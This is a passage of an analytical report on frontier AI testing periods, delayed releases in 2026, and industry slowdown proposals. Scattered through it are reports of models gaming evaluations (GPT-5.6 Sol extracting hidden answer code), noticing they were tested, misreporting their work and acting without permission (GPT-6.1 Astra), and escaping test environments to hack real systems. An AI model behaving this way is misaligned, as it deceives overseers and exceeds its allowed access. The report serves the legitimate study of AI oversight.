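| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Several groups | – | "A number of weeks," perhaps partly after launch | – |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Experts recruited by OpenAI | About 10 weeks | – | – |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 15 days | 12 days | – |
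| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 9 days | 6 days | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | – | – | Mostly 1 week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | 7 days | – |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | – | – | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks | – | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | Less than 1 week | – |
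| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | About 2 weeks | – | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | At least 11 days | – | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | – | 1 week | At least 2–3 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | – | – | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | – | 1 week | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 days | – | – |
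| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Up to 4 weeks | 8 days | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | METR | At least 13 days | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | No access | None | None |

The longest periods, for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, cover whole programs of outside testing. OpenAI started recruiting experts for GPT-4 seven months before launch, but each expert may have had the model for less time than that. The later figures mostly cover a single organization's testing, so comparing them with the GPT-4 and GPT-4o figures exaggerates the decline in testing time.

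Comparisons of testing periods are fairer when they follow the same evaluator and developer over time. METR had 6 to 12 days with OpenAI's models in September 2024, three weeks in August 2025 and two weeks that November. UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's models in September 2025, eight days in November and three working days in February 2026. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that UK AISI got no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release.

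In these two series, outside testing has commonly lasted a week or two since late 2024. Because one series mostly rises and the other mostly falls, they don't show that outside testing has become steadily shorter across the industry.

The GPT-5.6 Sol row shows the time from June 26, when METR published its assessment, to July 9, the date on OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). METR didn't publish how long it had access to the model.

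### Reports that OpenAI compressed its tests

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI staff had squeezed their tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date set by company leaders. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

Outside experts had been testing versions of GPT-4o for about ten weeks by then. Both accounts can be true, because a developer can run long outside tests and still rush its own final checks. The cause of the rush is less clear. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, so it may have chosen the date in response to Google. But staff can also hurry to meet a date that matters little, like the drug reviewers who approved more drugs before holidays.

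In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with newer models such as o3. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that people involved said the tests were less thorough and lacked sufficient resources, and that OpenAI wanted to release faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester who called the change "reckless."

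OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

METR tested o3 and o4-mini for at least 15 days, which is longer than the most extreme accounts of shortened testing suggest. Other testers may have had much less time. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had not run one kind of test, which is better evidence of reduced testing than the number of days.

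OpenAI had committed to testing whether fine-tuned versions of its models, meaning versions trained further on relevant material, could help with threats such as biological weapons. These tests are meant to show what a determined expert could get from a model, and they require custom data and outside specialists. OpenAI had reportedly run them only on older, less capable models. Its safety report for o3-mini included a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models.

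Automation can explain why a test takes fewer days, but not why a developer would skip it for its strongest models. On this point, OpenAI said that no standard requires fine-tuning and that the company follows best practices and documents its methods.

This is the most direct evidence so far that competition led a developer to test a particular model less. But it relies on anonymous testers who may not have known everything their colleagues were doing. Their account also concerns competition in general, so it doesn't establish that the developer tested less because each model earns revenue for only a short time.

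### What a short period prevents

Apollo Research received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo therefore expected to learn little without substantial new experiments, which would have taken significant time.

Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment of the model, and Anthropic released it on February 5. According to a summary that Apollo helped write for the system card, Apollo's testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

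More time would have let Apollo try those experiments, but they might not have worked, because a model that recognizes one set of tests may recognize the next. The existing tests were uninformative because the model was aware of being tested, and the short testing period made it hard to replace them.

UK AISI reached a result on the same model in three working days because it already had suitable tests. It gave the model chances to sabotage AI safety research and found no sabotage. AISI warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that the model might behave differently outside a test. When AISI showed the model a real conversation and a simulated one, the model identified the simulated one 80 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for Opus 4.5.

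AISI found that the model mentioned being tested in only 2.3 percent of interactions, while Apollo observed high levels of such remarks. These findings don't contradict each other, because the evaluators used different scenarios and possibly different versions of the model, but a longer testing period would have given them a chance to work out why their results differed.

In its eight days with GPT-5.5, SecureBio ran four tests of biological knowledge and two sets of practical computer tasks, and three experts spent about 22 hours in conversation with the model. The model scored higher than the human experts on the knowledge tests. SecureBio didn't systematically test whether a motivated user could get past the model's refusals, and it was uncertain how well the safeguards would hold. It had chosen not to focus on that question, so lack of time may not be why the testing was limited.

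#### Checking the final version

Testing can also end before the safeguards are final. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said its own outside testing campaigns had confirmed the fix. AISI could not verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI attributed this to a configuration problem in the version it had given AISI.

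The six hours show that a short test can be very productive. But a developer that learns of a flaw shortly before launch has to fix it and give testers time to check the new version. If the schedule covers only the first test, the developer releases revised safeguards that outsiders haven't checked.

#### Problems that extra days may not solve

METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measuring each task by how long it takes a human expert. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. For example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

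| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It based its judgment that the model was not far beyond others partly on test scores OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI progress. Running the same tasks for another week wouldn't have resolved the disagreement, but METR might have used the time to build tasks that were harder to cheat on.

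METR also wanted to know whether later models would just get better at evading OpenAI's monitoring. The kind of access mattered more than its length here, since METR said that testing before release can't answer this question without deep access to the company's internal systems.

#### Time pressure inside the developer

Anthropic reported that its staff used Opus 4.6 to debug the systems that were testing it, analyze the results and fix problems "under time pressure." It noted that a misaligned model could use this role to influence its own evaluation. Anthropic did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6, but warned that staff on compressed schedules may accept code they don't fully understand.

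Anthropic also left out 3 of the 40 challenges in a public cybersecurity test because of "infrastructural and timing constraints." This probably made little difference, since the model solved nearly all the others. The help with debugging matters more, because it could lower the quality of a test without changing how many tests Anthropic runs or how long they take.

### Whether testing shrinks when rivals release

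If rivalry shortens testing, testing periods should be shorter when a competitor is about to release a model. The published dates don't show this pattern, but they include almost no times when no release was near, so there is little to compare against. In the marketplace that Zhang and colleagues studied, rivals released a comparable version more than once every two weeks.

Four of the releases in the table came within three days of a major competitor's:

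| Release | Nearby rival release | Time spent on outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.5, 3 days later | METR, about 1 week |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1, 2 days earlier | METR, 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Gemini 3 Pro, 1 day earlier | METR, 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex, same day | UK AISI, 3 working days |

The testing periods range from three working days to three weeks, so a rival's release around the same time doesn't predict much about their length. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern anyway, and a rival's release date is a poor measure of competitive pressure. A developer may shorten testing because of a rumored launch, even if the rival then releases late, and a surprise launch can't shorten testing that has already finished.

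A better way to tell whether rivalry shortens testing would be to compare the testing time a developer originally planned with the time it allowed, and to record what it knew about its rivals when it changed the plan. Developers don't generally publish such records, so the case that rivalry shortens testing relies on what insiders say about their employers' motives.

However, OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release over several weeks in 2026 while it strengthened and tested its protections. So a developer under heavy competitive pressure can still wait, at least when it has identified a serious danger.

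### Other reasons for short periods

#### Automated tests

OpenAI's explanation that automation saves time is plausible. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning with detecting many cases of cheating and helping to show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI simulated the model's behavior on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and used other AI models to search for jailbreaks. People couldn't do that much testing by hand in a reasonable time.

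Automation helps less when people have to design new tests. OpenAI had to do this for Astra after it finished training the model, and Apollo would have had to do it for Opus 4.6.

#### Smaller steps between versions

A developer that releases often may need to test each version less if less has changed, but a small change in version number can come with a large change in ability. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Opus 4.5. The new version scored almost the same on a common test of software engineering (80.8 percent, compared with 80.9), but its score on a test of abstract reasoning rose from 37.6 to 68.8 percent.

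Even a small improvement can matter if the model is close to a dangerous threshold. Anthropic's standard tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 could automate the work of a junior researcher, so the company relied partly on a survey of 16 employees. None thought the model could fully do the job, but some thought it might with much better supporting software. A developer in that position needs more evidence about each new version.

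#### Testing earlier versions

Developers can start slow tests before they finish a model. Anthropic did this with its trials of whether Opus 4.6 could help people plan biological attacks, because those trials take longer than automated tests. It ran them on an earlier version, then used automated tests to check that the earlier version's dangerous abilities were similar to those of the released model.

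Testing an earlier version of a model can make the final testing period look shorter without reducing total testing time. But later training may change the model in ways that a comparison of the two versions misses. A former OpenAI employee called relying on intermediate versions bad practice, while the company said those versions were nearly identical to the final models.

#### More testers at once

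Calendar days don't measure how much work evaluators do. For GPT-5, Microsoft assigned more than 70 experts to look for weaknesses over several weeks, although Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and so not an independent tester. SecureBio's three experts spent a total of 22 hours conversing with GPT-5.5, or about seven hours each. If a developer halved the length of its testing and doubled the number of testers, the table would show only the shorter period.

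Extra people help if they can work in parallel. Apollo had a problem with Opus 4.6 because it first had to develop new experiments, and a larger team might not have developed them much faster.

#### What developers choose to disclose

The table covers only releases with a published testing period, and developers decide what most system cards contain. A release missing from the table could have had a long test, a short one or none.

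It can be hard to tell how long a model was tested before release, as Gemini 2.5 Pro shows. In August 2025, British lawmakers complained that Google had published the model's safety report late and without substantive detail about outside tests. Google told Fortune (2025) that UK AISI and other outside testers check its models and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception." But Google had given AISI the model only after its release in March, so AISI's testing couldn't have affected the decision to release it.

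Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, told Fortune that the late report might mean Google had released the model before finishing its tests. He said Google might instead have finished them and been withholding the results until the model's full launch.

The case of Mythos 5.1 is similarly hard to interpret, because nobody has explained why UK AISI had no access to the model. Some weeks earlier, AISI had reported that Anthropic's models took unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs, most of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic then paused some outside cybersecurity tests and tightened its security. These measures could explain why AISI had no access, even if Anthropic had no wish to launch sooner. Other outside groups did test Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic, one of them saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't meant to reach.

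### Clauses about rivals' releases

OpenAI's safety policy lets it respond to a rival by changing the safeguards it requires. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, covers the case where another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI then "may adjust" its own requirements, under these conditions:

- It must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed.
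- It must acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
- It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

METR was still using version 2 when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, since replaced, had a similar clause that let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate it.

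Both clauses concern the protections around a model, not the time spent testing it. A developer that used OpenAI's clause properly would have extra work before release, because it would have to assess the rival's system and the effect of its own change. The clause also applies only if the rival lacks safeguards, so it wouldn't cover losing customers to a competitor with good safeguards, which is the ordinary commercial pressure that a short window creates.

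The danger is that OpenAI itself would judge whether the conditions hold, and would do so when it had the most to gain from a favorable answer. Google has similar discretion over outside testing, because its *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for outside parties only "where required or appropriate."

### Twenty business days and what is binding

The clearest minimum testing time is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which since July 2025 has described at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, similarly describes 20 business days as often necessary for substantially new systems.

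Among recent releases, GPT-5 comes closest to the EU figure of 20 business days. METR first got access on July 10, 2025, exactly 20 business days before launch, although its evaluation took only about 15 of them. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for six weekdays, including Good Friday. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, or 15 percent of the EU figure.

These comparisons don't show that any developer broke the code. The 20 days apply to evaluations in general, so a developer could meet the figure through its own staff's work. The wording also allows exceptions.

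| Measure | Legal force | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Evaluate the most powerful models for serious risks, with no fixed number of days |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a recognized way to show compliance with the act | Normally allow at least 20 business days for an evaluation |
| AEF-1 | Voluntary | Often allow 20 business days for substantially new systems |
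| California's SB 53 | Binding | Publish a safety framework and report how far outside evaluators took part |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors |

The last row refers to the commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire the auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later. An auditor could check whether a company follows its own testing rules, which would help expose skipped tests, but hiring one doesn't guarantee anyone a set number of days with a model.

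A binding minimum of 20 business days could be expensive if the clock started only when the model was finished. For a developer that now allows one week, it would add three weeks. Under the earlier assumptions for a version whose revenue halves every 12 weeks, those three weeks would cost about 16 percent of the version's value in a market without growth, or 9 to 11 percent in a growing one. The developer could avoid this loss by giving evaluators a nearly finished version three weeks sooner. It would still need a shorter check of the final model and its safeguards, the step that failed for GPT-5.5.

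Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that short testing periods and limited access both seem to result from developers granting access voluntarily. A fixed minimum testing period would address the short periods, but evaluators would still depend on the company in other ways. For example, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff reviewed METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR understood that they were checking for confidential information, and METR didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

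## AI releases delayed or restricted in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models they could have sold, while rivals released comparable ones every few weeks. These decisions suggest that short appropriability windows do not always lead developers to rush releases.

| Date | Developer | What it held back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | A leap in hacking ability |
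| September 28 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, permanently | Deception and acting without permission |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Training of its next model, by at least six weeks | Time to improve security and alignment |
| November 30 | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models, with no end date | Weak protection against misuse |

The November date is when Anthropic announced its decisions. Companies have more reason to publicize a delay than a shortened test, so these cases can't show how common caution is.

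### Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, which used it to secure their own software in a program called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

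Other customers waited about two months, until June 9, when Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class with stricter safeguards. Under the earlier assumptions, a version whose revenue halves every 12 weeks would lose about 40 percent of its value by missing nine weeks of sales in a flat market, or 24 to 30 percent in a growing one. Anthropic probably lost less, because its older models stayed on sale and a seven-month lead should erode more slowly than a typical version's.

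OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had made a similar jump in hacking ability, in April too. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale anyway.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the release over safety concerns (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more prone to pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The model was nonetheless better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks alone.

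Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI a modest amount. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other GPT-6 models the week before the cancellation. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. Customers could keep paying for GPT-6 in the meantime, so OpenAI lost only the extra revenue that GPT-6.1 would have earned. OpenAI will also use the same base model for further research, according to a summary by Davis (2026), so it didn't waste all of the training cost.

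Frequent releases can therefore make it easier for a developer to be cautious. It loses less by canceling one version if the previous one is still new and the next is only weeks away.

### Anthropic's November decisions

Anthropic's chief executive made the announcement in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by six weeks, from November to January. Some coverage merged this delay with other decisions. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a release.

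Anthropic delayed pretraining mainly to gain time to improve its models' alignment and the security of their weights, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

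Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that block misuse. It also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Zhang and colleagues' demand model, a leading developer that fell six weeks behind would have a market share about a fifth lower than if it had kept pace, assuming the whole delay carries through to later releases. Anthropic can keep improving its methods in the meantime, so the next model may be better when training starts. The release pause could cost more, because it stops sales of models that are closer to launch. In both cases, Anthropic's current models, including Fable 5.2, released on November 9, stay on sale.

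#### How much the delay slows AI development

A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favors a pause in AI research, predicts that Anthropic's training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

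Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The group expects these waiting periods to have much larger effects:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
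| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The effects of a waiting period add up because it applies to every new model, while the training delay happens only once. These figures are medians of wide ranges, and they depend on developers keeping the waiting periods in place as AI automates more research.

Anthropic said it wanted the delay to improve security and alignment, which the 2-to-3-day figure doesn't measure. Six weeks of security work could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay.

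A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a false public claim.

### Why the companies held back

No single explanation fits every case. GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a company applying a safety standard, because OpenAI's tests found specific faults and the company then dropped the product. But those faults would also have annoyed customers, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to drop it too.

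#### Customers who pay for safer models

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how customers can reward safety. One developer supplies an AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot saves each agency money but sometimes gives a traveler bad legal advice, and the agency pays for the mistake. The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency can add its own safety training before competing for travelers.

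An agency's cost per sale is

cost = a + b / n^β

Here, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive accidents are, and n is the amount of useful safety training data. β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the cost of accidents.

A safer model saves the agencies money, so they will pay more for it. The developer therefore gains from safety even if nobody blames it for accidents. But it may invest too little in safety, because it recovers only part of the benefit in fees. Suppose extra training would save the agencies $100 million and the developer could recover half of that. It would spend $40 million on the training but not $60 million, even though the savings would exceed the cost in both cases.

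Competition gives the agencies another reason to invest. For example, two agencies might offer moderately similar services, each with costs equal to half the highest price any traveler would pay. In Tsoy's equations, if safety training cuts one agency's costs by a fifth, its profit, before fixed fees and the cost of the training, rises by 60 percent and its rival's falls by 13 percent. If both cut their costs by that much, each one's profit rises by only 44 percent. Because part of the gain comes from taking a rival's business, agencies tend to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

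This could help explain the GPT-6.1 decision, since a company whose AI agent lies about its work or uses tools without permission suffers much of the harm. It doesn't explain the restrictions on Mythos Preview, because the likely victims there were people whose systems a user might attack, and a customer planning such an attack won't pay extra for a model that refuses to help.

Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and represents spending on training data, not time spent testing. The main model also has only one developer, so it can't show what customers would do if a rival offered a more capable but less safe product.

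#### Reputation and liability

Reputation mattered more by autumn. Over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked real systems, so another incident soon afterward would have been especially damaging.

Amodei argues that a good safety record also attracts staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission, but he gives no figures. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had listed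 its shares less than two weeks before the essay appeared. Amodei therefore also had investors to reassure.

Lawsuits could make a developer more careful once its own tests have found a serious fault, because the results might be used as evidence that it acted unreasonably. But neither company gave liability as a reason for holding back. Amodei wants to keep developers liable for harm they cause through carelessness but thinks liability alone isn't enough to ensure safety, and Mowshowitz agrees.

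#### Government pressure

Politics could plausibly have influenced the November decisions. Voters had just shown their anger about AI in the midterm elections, and the leader of the House Democrats had promised to make AI regulation a priority. In his essay, Amodei proposes new laws and presents Anthropic's actions as first steps toward following them voluntarily. If Congress passed such laws, Anthropic's rivals would have to accept similar delays. But the election can't explain why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview seven months earlier.

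#### Computing power and copying

A developer without enough computing capacity to serve everyone loses little by turning some customers away. A shortage could have made the Mythos Preview restriction cheaper for Anthropic, but a developer can also handle a shortage by raising its price or limiting each customer's use. Anthropic chose customers who would use the model for defense, which fits its stated concern about hacking better than it fits a shortage.

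Sen and colleagues point out that limiting access also makes distillation harder. Anthropic may have welcomed this side effect, but it sold a model of the same class to the public two months later, which would have ended most of the protection.

The risk of theft might explain the training delay. Someone who stole the finished weights could run the model without its safeguards, and Anthropic could lose its technical lead at once. Better security protects both the public and the company's returns, so a developer that relies on secrecy can have a commercial reason to wait. Distillation can't explain the delay, because a model that doesn't exist yet has no outputs to copy.

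### Why an unreleased model can still be dangerous

Withholding a model from the market prevents the public from misusing it, but the model can still cause harm while the developer uses it internally. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, which made the testing itself dangerous. More testing of this kind makes people safer only if the developer can contain the models.

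Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI paused some training after the attack. By mid-August, its research staff were using AI agents to do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked. An unreleased model can therefore still benefit its developer by speeding up work on the next one. This means the developer loses less by withholding a model, but the faster work may also bring more dangerous models sooner.

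How much limiting access helps also depends on the type of danger. Anthropic said it was mainly worried about what outsiders could do with Mythos Preview, so limiting access addressed the problem directly. GPT-6.1's faults were in its own behavior, and with access limited, it could still act without permission inside OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out different protections for research, internal use and public release. The company also argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error.

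Anthropic's limits on internal use address the same problem. The company has also given METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture access to its models similar to what employees have, which could let outsiders notice a problem before release. Critics of the industry want much more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour.

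### Proposals to slow down together

Both companies want their rivals to slow down too. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, and that commercial incentives can make the risks worse. The November essay proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and permanent outside evaluators at each company. The laws would also let governments block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

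Amodei's 60-to-90-day waiting period would restrict only the use of a new model in research on later ones. A developer could still sell the model during that time, so the rule wouldn't directly shorten the brief period in which it can profit from the model before competitors catch up.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, says the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, objects that such limits amount to no limits at all.

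Any agreement needs a common measure of ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A model that always gives the correct next token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity could also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text.

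The companies also disagree with some of their critics about what to limit. Amodei prefers to halt training when safeguards fall behind, because this rewards developers for making their models safer. He is less enthusiastic about capping the computing power used for AI research. Lifland prefers the caps and thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China.

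A joint slowdown would reduce the commercial cost of waiting, because rivals would improve less in the meantime. But the leading company would reach a limit on ability first and lose its advantage as others caught up. Developers outside the agreement could also keep improving their models. If open-weight developers didn't join, for example, they could keep taking customers from closed ones.

### The case against slowing releases

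Opponents of delay argue that defenders need powerful AI at least as much as attackers do. Pachocki, who wants developers to slow down voluntarily, considers the need to build defenses the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. OpenAI likewise describes a brief "defender's window" in which AI could help people fix software flaws before the ability to exploit them becomes widespread. If so, a late release could leave hospitals and other organizations exposed for longer. Project Glasswing partly addressed this problem by giving some defenders a model that the public couldn't use, but it helped only the organizations that Anthropic chose.

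Delaying AI releases can also mean losing benefits outside cybersecurity. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within a decade. He supports slowing down but rejects a complete stop, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He estimates that American models lead Chinese models by no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A delay of a few weeks would use up only a small part of that lead, so the fear of losing it is a much stronger argument against a long pause by the United States alone than against a short delay.

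Improve the News' *anthropic urges ai labs to pause frontier development* summarizes another objection, that developers need practical experience to build defenses against misuse and that governments shouldn't regulate systems that don't exist yet. Experience helps developers study and block common attacks, but it is a poor way to learn about a catastrophe because the first case may do enormous harm.

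Others distrust the companies' motives. The policy analyst Adam Thierer called it outrageous for the leading developers to ask governments to slow the whole sector, according to StationLM's *The AI Daily Brief*. Expensive rules can keep out small competitors, and in Tsoy's model, strict safety requirements can drive a developer out of the market. OpenAI says that competition gives people more choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. An agreement to slow down could weaken that competition, especially if the companies it binds also decide when to lift the limits.

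## Where the comparison between drugs and AI fails

The drug studies are the best evidence on how companies respond to shorter windows, but AI developers work under different conditions. Most of the differences suggest that the pressure to cut AI testing is stronger than the drug evidence implies, though one suggests it is weaker.

### Permission to sell

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* requires the company to submit full reports of its investigations into whether the drug is safe and works. The company and the FDA can agree beforehand on the design and size of the main trials. Once testing begins, that agreement can change only if both sides consent in writing or if the FDA identifies a substantial scientific issue essential to judging the drug. When someone worried that waivers would let companies sell drugs without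 adequate clinical data, the FDA replied that a waiver only gives a company another way to meet the requirements.

No US regulator has to approve an AI model. The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary program. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before the models go to selected partners. The Next Web reports that an earlier draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review, but Trump rejected it in May. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* notes that the final order rules out any new "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026)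 describes the White House's September accord as another arrangement in which companies police themselves.

The same commercial pressure can therefore have different effects in the two industries. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a product earns a steady $10 million a week until a fixed date, and that testing initially saves the firm $20 million a week, a benefit that halves every four weeks. The table shows the firm's profit after all other costs:

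| Window | Released at once | After 20 weeks of required tests | After the 4 weeks the firm would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $100 million | $12 million | $118 million |
| Two weeks shorter | $80 million | −$8 million | $98 million |

The shorter window makes the firm drop the product if tests are required. If they aren't, the firm releases it after four weeks of testing with either window.

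But if a rival's arrival raised the cost of waiting to $20 million a week, the unregulated firm would skip testing altogether, while the regulated firm could only run the full tests or abandon the product. The drug evidence understates how much AI developers might cut testing, because the law mostly prevents drug companies from cutting theirs. That evidence probably overstates how many products AI developers would abandon.

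### Copies and better models

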